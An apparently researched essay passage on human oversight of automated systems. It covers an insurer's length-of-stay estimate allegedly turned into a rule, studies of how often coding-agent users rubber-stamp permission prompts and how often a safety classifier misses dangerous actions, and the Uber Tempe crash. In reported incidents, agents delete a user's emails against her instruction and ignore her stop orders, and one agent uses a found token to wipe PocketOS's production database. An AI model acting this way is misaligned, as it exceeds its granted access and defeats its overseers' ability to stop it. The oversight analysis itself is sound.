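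Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The software had not changed and the X-rays were a random sample, so the rise probably came from the readers. They may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or they may have learned when the software was right. The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring platform, and eight readers are too few to show how common the pattern is.

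Mass General Brigham's silent run provides a cleaner reference because no clinician saw the new sepsis model's scores, so the model could not have influenced treatment. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy every week for more than five months and found no drift. A hospital that does this before launch will know how accurate the model is on its own patients, and it can repeat the run for each new version. But once the alerts go live, new accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the silent ones, because some flagged patients will recover because of the alerts.

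## nH Predict in US health insurance: when an estimate is treated as a rule

At one of the two British trusts, readers came to agree with their X-ray software more often, although nobody had changed the software. An employer can produce the same effect, on purpose or by accident, by measuring how closely its staff's decisions match a model's output. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses it when reviewing how long to keep paying for that care. Journalists and patients say naviHealth's staff had to treat the estimate as a rule. UnitedHealth says the program helps people plan and that doctors decide what to cover. No court has yet ruled on which account is right.

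### Where the estimate enters the decision

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides the benefits under a contract with the government. A patient who is too weak to go home from hospital may enter a skilled nursing facility, which Medicare covers only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day. The insurer can refuse to pay before admission, in a check called prior authorisation, or end coverage during the stay, after what it calls a continued stay review.

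naviHealth has done both kinds of review for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn declarations attached, describes the work. nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates the length of stay, the likely recovery and the help the patient will need afterwards. About 1,500 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, handle continued stays. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If the coordinator can't establish that more care is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all of them doctors, makes the decision.

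The estimate also helps to set the date of the review, although UnitedHealth says the coordinator has the final say. At the review, somebody considers whether to stop paying. A patient with an estimate of 17 days may face that question two weeks before one with an estimate of 31 days, even if both are recovering at the same speed.

### What STAT reported

Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter. naviHealth's assessments of her repeatedly referred to the algorithm's predictions. Two days before her payments were denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is direct evidence that a doctor used the estimate when judging coverage, but it is only one case, and her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, rather than UnitedHealth.

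STAT's "Denied by AI" series also reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. The series' entry in the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who did not comply could lose their jobs, and calls the 1% an "overall target".

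Such a target puts more pressure on a single coordinator than on the company as a whole. Suppose the estimates average 17 days and are right on average, while individual patients' needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator who let each of 20 patients stay as long as necessary would finish within 1% of the projected total only about 8% of the time. Across 10,000 patients, the differences would mostly cancel out, and the company would meet the target about 97% of the time without anyone shortening a stay. A 1% target is therefore a reasonable company-wide check on the model, but it is almost impossible for a single coordinator to meet reliably without adjusting patients' stays to fit.

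### What the official figures show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024), all three refused requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) at far higher rates than other requests between 2019 and 2022. Axios (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose every year while it was automating its process. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth quote the Senate figures for that rate as 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022.

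The rise is weak evidence about nH Predict. naviHealth was already reviewing requests in the second half of 2019, so that year is a poor baseline. The figures concern requests for care, whereas the targets STAT reported concerned how long patients stayed. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth states under oath that it does not use nH Predict. The Senate report also discusses several other automated tools.

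A later federal review separates naviHealth from other reviewers. In HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, the US health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 Medicare Advantage organisations:

| Who reviewed the request | Share of requests denied |
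|---|---|
| naviHealth | 14% |
| Insurers that reviewed requests themselves | 11% |
| Other contractors | 9% |
| All reviewers | 12% |

When patients appealed, the insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials and 95% of all denials. naviHealth issued more than half of the denials, so unless its patients appealed far more often than others, the insurers must also have reversed about nine in ten of the other denials that were appealed. The problem with first decisions therefore extends beyond naviHealth.

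The figures also can't measure the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth says it stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year earlier. After the inspector general's reports, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* that two senators had demanded records from the same three insurers.

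### The Lokken lawsuit and UnitedHealth's reply

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a commentary by an industry critic, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued in November 2023.

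The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth's "recommendations" dictated coverage, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) describes a profit-motivated scheme in which UnitedHealth ended most of the plaintiffs' stays after 8 to 19 days. Nobody has tested these allegations at trial.

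UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they judge each patient individually by Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Its brief says medical directors "have never relied" on the program to deny admission, which goes further than the sworn declaration it cites. In that declaration, Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, says in the present tense that naviHealth does not use the program to deny care.

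Druga also states that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a medical director. The doctors therefore probably had access to the estimate throughout that period. This makes "never relied" hard to support without their records, although it doesn't show that they followed the estimate. She doesn't say why the practice changed in 2023.

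In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. They concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court will not decide whether each patient deserved more care. In September 2025 it refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs.

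The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 is the most useful ruling for outsiders. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's goals, including whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and on any savings the company projected from buying naviHealth. The order also covers the performance measures, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code, data or rules. The order expressly postpones the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

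In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. By August the parties were disputing a new defence based on filed rates, which *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) says UnitedHealth raised more than a year late. Georgetown Law's list of the case's major filings up to September 18, 2026 includes no ruling on the wider class or the merits.

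### How an estimate can become a rule

A de facto policy is a rule that people follow in practice although nobody with authority adopted it. An estimate can turn into one in five steps, and the public evidence for nH Predict covers the earlier steps much better than the later ones:

| Step | Evidence about nH Predict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate becomes the default | It helps to set the date of the coverage review | Conceded by UnitedHealth, for review dates only |
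| Departures need a justification | Employees argued for longer stays and doctors deferred to the algorithm | Reported by STAT |
| The employer measures staff against the default | Targets of 3% and then 1%, with a threat of dismissal | Reported by STAT, alleged in part in the lawsuit |
| Staff override the estimate less often | No public override rates | Inferred |
| Managers take the low override rate as proof of accuracy | None public | Inferred |

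An estimate could start to become a rule through ordinary scheduling. A coordinator with no strong view might accept the suggested review date, and the patient, the family and the nursing facility would start planning around it. Anyone who wanted a longer stay would then have to explain why this patient is different.

naviHealth's written procedure should push the other way, since a coordinator can approve more days alone but must involve a doctor to end coverage. Approval is the easier course unless something makes it costly. A personal target would do that, because every extension would count against the coordinator while a referral would pass the decision to somebody else. The third step is therefore the important one in this case, and it rests on STAT's reporting until the court records become public.

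An override is a decision to depart from the estimate. If *e* is the share of patients who need longer than the estimate and *c* is the share of those whose stays the staff actually extend, then the override rate is:

*o* = *e* × *c*

Suppose 30% of patients need a longer stay than the program predicts. If the staff extend all of those stays, the override rate is 30%. If they extend only one in ten because they fear missing a target, the rate falls to 3%, and a manager sees 97% agreement between the staff and the program. A program that is wrong for only 3% of patients would produce the same 97% if the staff corrected every error. The manager can't distinguish these two cases by the override rate alone, and the same problem arises when people approve a coding agent's actions by habit.

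Length-of-stay records can mislead in the same way. If payment stops on day 17 and the patient leaves that day, the 17-day estimate looks correct, whatever the patient needed. A manager who compares each year's agreement with the previous year's also has a shifting baseline, so a gradual loss of independent judgement would look like steady performance.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers examined it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan argued that the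 people involved were following NASA's rules as they understood them, and she rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly traded safety for the launch schedule.

The nH Predict case partly fits Vaughan's account. The stated standard was individual judgement by clinicians, and employees' objections and reversed denials were warnings. But the case lacks evidence that naviHealth examined those warnings and decided they were acceptable, which is the central step in Vaughan's account. The feedback was also worse than NASA's. Engineers could inspect the O-rings from recovered boosters, but a patient who goes home too early and never appeals gives the insurer no sign that anything went wrong.

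The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knowingly put profit ahead of patients, which is close to the kind of explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA. If the documents on projected savings support them, normalisation of deviance would add little. It would explain more if the documents show that managers sincerely believed the estimates and came to treat each complaint as an exception.

### Practical drift

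Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The written procedures assumed close coordination between the fighters, the helicopters and the crew of a radar plane. On most days these groups could work separately, so each adjusted the procedures to suit its own tasks. Helicopter crews, for example, did not switch to the identification code that the fighters would check for inside the no-fly zone. This did no harm until the groups had to depend on one another and each assumed that the others were following the written rules.

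Something similar could happen between a coordinator and a medical director. The coordinator might accept the estimated date and trust the doctor to catch any mistake. The doctor might see that the estimate agrees with a referral from someone who has dealt with the patient, and assume that somebody has already considered the patient's condition. Each would then be relying on the other for the independent judgement that the procedure requires. STAT's report that doctors deferred to the algorithm is consistent with this, but there is no public evidence of what the coordinators or doctors assumed.

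The main difficulty with applying Snook's idea of practical drift here is where the pressure came from. In Snook's account, people doing the work move away from rules that their superiors still believe in. STAT reported that the company set a target and later tightened it. If that is right, managers changed the practice, and a simple explanation based on incentives works better than practical drift. Practical drift would fit a milder version of events, in which the 1% target applied to the company as a whole and local supervisors gradually turned it into a rule for each coordinator.

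### The case for following the estimate

Keeping stays close to an estimate could be a deliberate and sensible policy. Without such a policy, two patients with the same needs may get very different amounts of care because one has a generous coordinator and the other a strict one. The program also draws on about six million past patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, far more than any nurse has seen. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement across 136 studies.

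UnitedHealth adds that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that the Medicare agency accepts such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Some nursing stays surely last longer than patients need. On this view, a low override rate means staff have stopped making exceptions on weak grounds, and a manager who introduced a good guideline would hope to see the rate fall.

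I find this a persuasive defence of using an estimate, but a much weaker defence of holding individual stays to a narrow target. nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed, while Medicare's test is whether this patient still needs daily skilled care. If the estimate is a median, half of all patients will stay longer even when the program is perfectly calibrated. A good guideline would therefore have regular exceptions, and the 3% and 1% limits, if they apply to each coordinator, leave almost no room for them.

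### Which records would settle the question

If UnitedHealth or naviHealth decided that stays should follow the estimate, there should be a dated approval with a responsible person, evidence of accuracy and a rule for exceptions. The AI Review Board's records are an obvious place to look for it. It would rule out drift by showing that the practice was an adopted policy. It could also damage UnitedHealth's defence, because the insurer promised its customers that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

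**Written targets** would show whether the 1% limit applied to the whole company, a team or one coordinator, and what happened to people who missed it. Coordinators decide which cases reach a doctor, so their incentives can affect denials, although UnitedHealth argued that their performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The March order requires UnitedHealth to produce these records.

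A reviewer can learn little from a single override rate, as the formula shows, but much more from comparing the rates before and after the target moved from 3% to 1%. If overrides fell when the target changed, while the model and the mix of patients stayed the same, the target is the likely cause. Better still, naviHealth could ask clinicians who have not seen the estimate to judge a random sample of patients. If those clinicians would have extended 30% of the stays and the coordinators extended 3%, the coordinators' agreement with the program is no evidence of its accuracy.

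**Appeal outcomes.** The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of challenged denials are reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% figure is widely repeated as the tool's error rate, but it can't describe denials in general because the few patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most.

In the inspector general's data, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of admission denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, or 17% of all denials. Based on these figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Even the lower figure assumes that a reversal means a mistake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial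 because losing before an independent reviewer would hurt its plan's quality rating.

To narrow that range, independent doctors would have to examine denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of affected patients, but the plaintiffs did not respond. Reviewers could judge each case in such a sample without seeing the estimate, then check whether the wrongful denials cluster around the estimated discharge date. Clustering would suggest that the estimate led to the denials, while an even spread over the stay would make a fault elsewhere in the reviews more likely.

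UnitedHealth could run this check itself without waiting for the court. Employees were already objecting when STAT investigated, and nearly three years have passed since the lawsuit began. The detection delay, as defined for the other cases, has no end date because UnitedHealth does not accept that the estimate ever became a rule. If its managers set the targets deliberately, they knew about the change from the start, and only the patients were unaware of it.

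## Coding agents: approval by habit and stopping in time

UnitedHealth can still review denials from several years ago. A person supervising a coding agent may have only seconds to step in, because the agent can delete a company's database with a single command. Many coding agents therefore ask permission before running risky commands, but users of the best-documented one, Anthropic's Claude Code, grant almost every request.

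### Tool calls and permission prompts

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that can act on a computer. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tool calls:

1. The user describes a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, edit it or run a command.
3. The surrounding software checks the request against the user's permission settings.
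4. If the settings allow it, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and writes the next call, until the task is finished.

A permission prompt pauses the work at the third step, when the software shows the proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. In Claude Code, users can also turn off further prompts for a type of command, or turn off all prompts.

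A user can let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt it, instead of approving each step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists this as one of four kinds of supervision among developers, who also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, and review its work afterwards. When an agent stops to ask for approval, a slow reviewer loses time but no data. If it runs without stopping, it keeps working while the person reads and thinks, so a slow reaction can add to the damage.

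### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

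Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain skill. A beginner who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Another reading is that supervision weakens through habit, because each harmless approval makes the next one easier, as each safe shuttle flight did in Vaughan's account of normalisation of deviance. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

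These figures don't show how many harmful actions people stopped, so they can't settle the question. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but Claude sorted the reasons into groups, and none of the most common groups was specifically for danger.

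The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. They may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Users' responses to permission prompts are more direct evidence of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%.

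Like naviHealth's override rate, a 97% approval rate isn't enough to distinguish habit from careful review. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether they notice danger.

### Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

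Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so researchers knew which request was harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

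The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their company's data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

In an independent experiment, people reviewed actions better but still made many mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant that handled email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Together, the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion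 of an old timesheet.

Some of this overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and without that action the share falls to 32%. Yan's participants may also have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

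Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the 140 rules, they set 114 to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and 60% of all overreaching actions went through. Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison. Still, an "ask" rule leaves the decision to the same person during a busy day.

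Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code may not reveal what such an action did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the program. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their behavior from memory.

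Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a tired user may approve an action they would refuse when rested.

These studies support the habit explanation, at least for prompts. They don't test how well experienced users interrupt an agent when something goes wrong. That depends on noticing the problem, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that users reliably will. Its 36 participants worked with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks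 or misread the evidence.

### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks actions that could do damage and blocks the dangerous ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, so the change partly made an existing habit official. Unlike the rule naviHealth allegedly followed, this one has a date and a published justification.

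In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 that it let through. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have blocked 943 in total, raising the rate by about half a percentage point.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic had collected 52 cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions while working for Anthropic employees, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

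The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If such errors are independent, a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one. The agent can usually find another way to continue, so these errors usually do little harm. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive already.

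### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions by chat. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

In an account reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue blamed the way the agent handles long conversations. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary, a step that developers call compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model has no record of it. Yue wrote that her request had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent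 "lost my original instruction". The test could not have revealed this fault because the small inbox did not trigger compaction.

Yue's diagnosis is that compaction dropped the instruction, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records this as her report. She was less sure about other possible causes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she said she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed one.

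Compaction at that point doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey her orders to stop, since she sent those later. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01 she told it not to do that. At 6:02 and again at 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. The software may have held her messages until the running task ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

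Yue needed about a minute to recognise the problem and decide what to do. The rest of the delay came from carrying out that decision, and better monitoring would not have shortened it. If she had given the agent read-only access to her email, it could still have suggested deletions but not made them, whatever the summary left out.

### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live data those firms relied on. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote before anyone had recovered the data.

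According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for testing, when a login failed. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway's reply came from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms much of this:

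| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the deletion | An agent used a token it had found | Confirmed |
| Safeguards in the API | No confirmation step | The deletion ran at once, with no way to undo it |
| Reach of the token | Every Railway token has full access | This one covered the whole account, but narrower kinds existed |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps offsite copies |
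| Duration | Nine seconds | No figure given |
| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | All data recovered |

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

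Crane's post relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the safety rules it broke. He can reasonably conclude that written rules did not protect him. But the confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards, when he asked for an explanation. A model can write a convincing account of a mistake without any reliable record of what caused it.

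### The disputed outage at Amazon

The agent's role is more disputed in a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a system for 13 hours. The engineers reportedly did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the interruption as brief and limited to one cost-tracking service in one region, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

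Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, also got Amazon to confirm the outage. Amazon's reply does not describe what Kiro did, so it conflicts with the newspaper's account less than it first appears to. The excessive permissions would have done no harm until somebody or something used them, and an engineer could indeed have made the same mistake. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This adds a check by a second person before the action, but it slows repairs when a colleague is asleep or busy.

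### Why watching is often too slow

A simple calculation shows when a person could stop an agent in time. Suppose the harm takes *T* seconds to complete, a person needs *r* seconds to understand it and react, and that person looks at the screen every *g* seconds. If the harm starts at a random moment between two looks, the chance of stopping it before it is complete is:

(*T* − *r*) / *g*

The chance can't fall below zero or rise above one. For *r*, eight seconds is a reasonable guess, since people in Yan's study who approved every action took about that long per prompt. The formula then gives:

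| Time until the harm is complete | Constant watching | A look every minute | A look every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 seconds | 100%, with a second to spare | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures overstate a person's chance of stopping the agent in time, because they assume that anyone who looks will recognise the danger. Most of Anthropic's testers did not, even with the command in front of them. The row for nine seconds also overstates the chances at PocketOS, because the deletion was a single request that could not be interrupted once the agent had sent it.

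Yue's case left more room for a late stop because the agent deleted emails in batches, and stopping late can still be worthwhile when damage accumulates. If the agent had worked at an even pace for three minutes, a person who looked once a minute would have stopped it after 38 seconds on average and saved almost four-fifths of the messages.

Constant watching also takes a lot of time. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer who watches one of these long turns from start to finish loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

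### Limits that don't depend on a quick reaction

Railway (2026) then announced that volumes deleted through its API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from its dashboard already did (last row of the table). Crane needed ten minutes to raise the alarm, which would have been well within that period. However, the delay means that Railway has to store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who urgently needs to erase something, such as a leaked password, has to wait or find another way. The service would still go down until somebody reversed the deletion.

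The same idea works for other actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task allows. This makes agents somewhat less useful, because a person has to send the emails that an agent only drafts.

If most actions are reversible, people can save their attention for the irreversible ones, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its business customers' software, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those would produce eight prompts per thousand actions, few enough for a person to read properly. But the software has to identify which actions are irreversible, and this can depend on how the action is carried out. In April, the same deletion on Railway could be undone when made from the dashboard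 but took effect immediately when made through the API.

Narrow permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and a token limited to that job could not have deleted a volume. But somebody must work out beforehand what each task requires, and the agent gets stuck if the permissions are too narrow. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of the computer, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. The limits must also cover any password the agent could find. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that searched configuration files for other tokens after a login failed, much as Crane says his did.

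Backups help only if the agent's credentials can't reach them. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, which averages 12 hours of work with daily backups and half an hour with hourly ones, though hourly backups need more storage. Restoring also takes time, as Crane's customers discovered, and it can't make a published secret private again.

Yue's messages could stop OpenClaw only if the software delivered them and the model obeyed. An external stop, such as a button that ends the program or cancels its access to the email account, would have worked without either. Such a stop can leave a job half finished, and cancelling a shared access token also disables every other program that uses it. If the alarm was false, the user may lose hours of the agent's work. A stop button on her phone could have saved Yue the run to her computer, but the deletion at PocketOS would have finished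 before anyone could have pressed one.

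## Robotaxis: seconds to take over and limits on remote staff

Unlike some of a coding agent's deletions, a collision cannot be undone. Companies that run self-driving cars use both safety drivers and remote staff to supervise them. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car, ready to take control within seconds. Remote staff work in an office and answer questions from driverless cars. They seldom have to react within a second, but each serves dozens of cars.

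### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and keep her hands and foot close to the controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data:

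| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
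| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The driver turns the steering wheel |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

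At 1.2 seconds, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than the system's limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system would check the hazard or the driver would take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the pause began. When the pause ended, the system still could not avoid a collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

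The alert sounded with 0.2 of the 5.6 seconds left. The driver began to steer 0.18 seconds later, but she had looked up about a second before impact, so she was probably reacting to what she saw rather than to the alert. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

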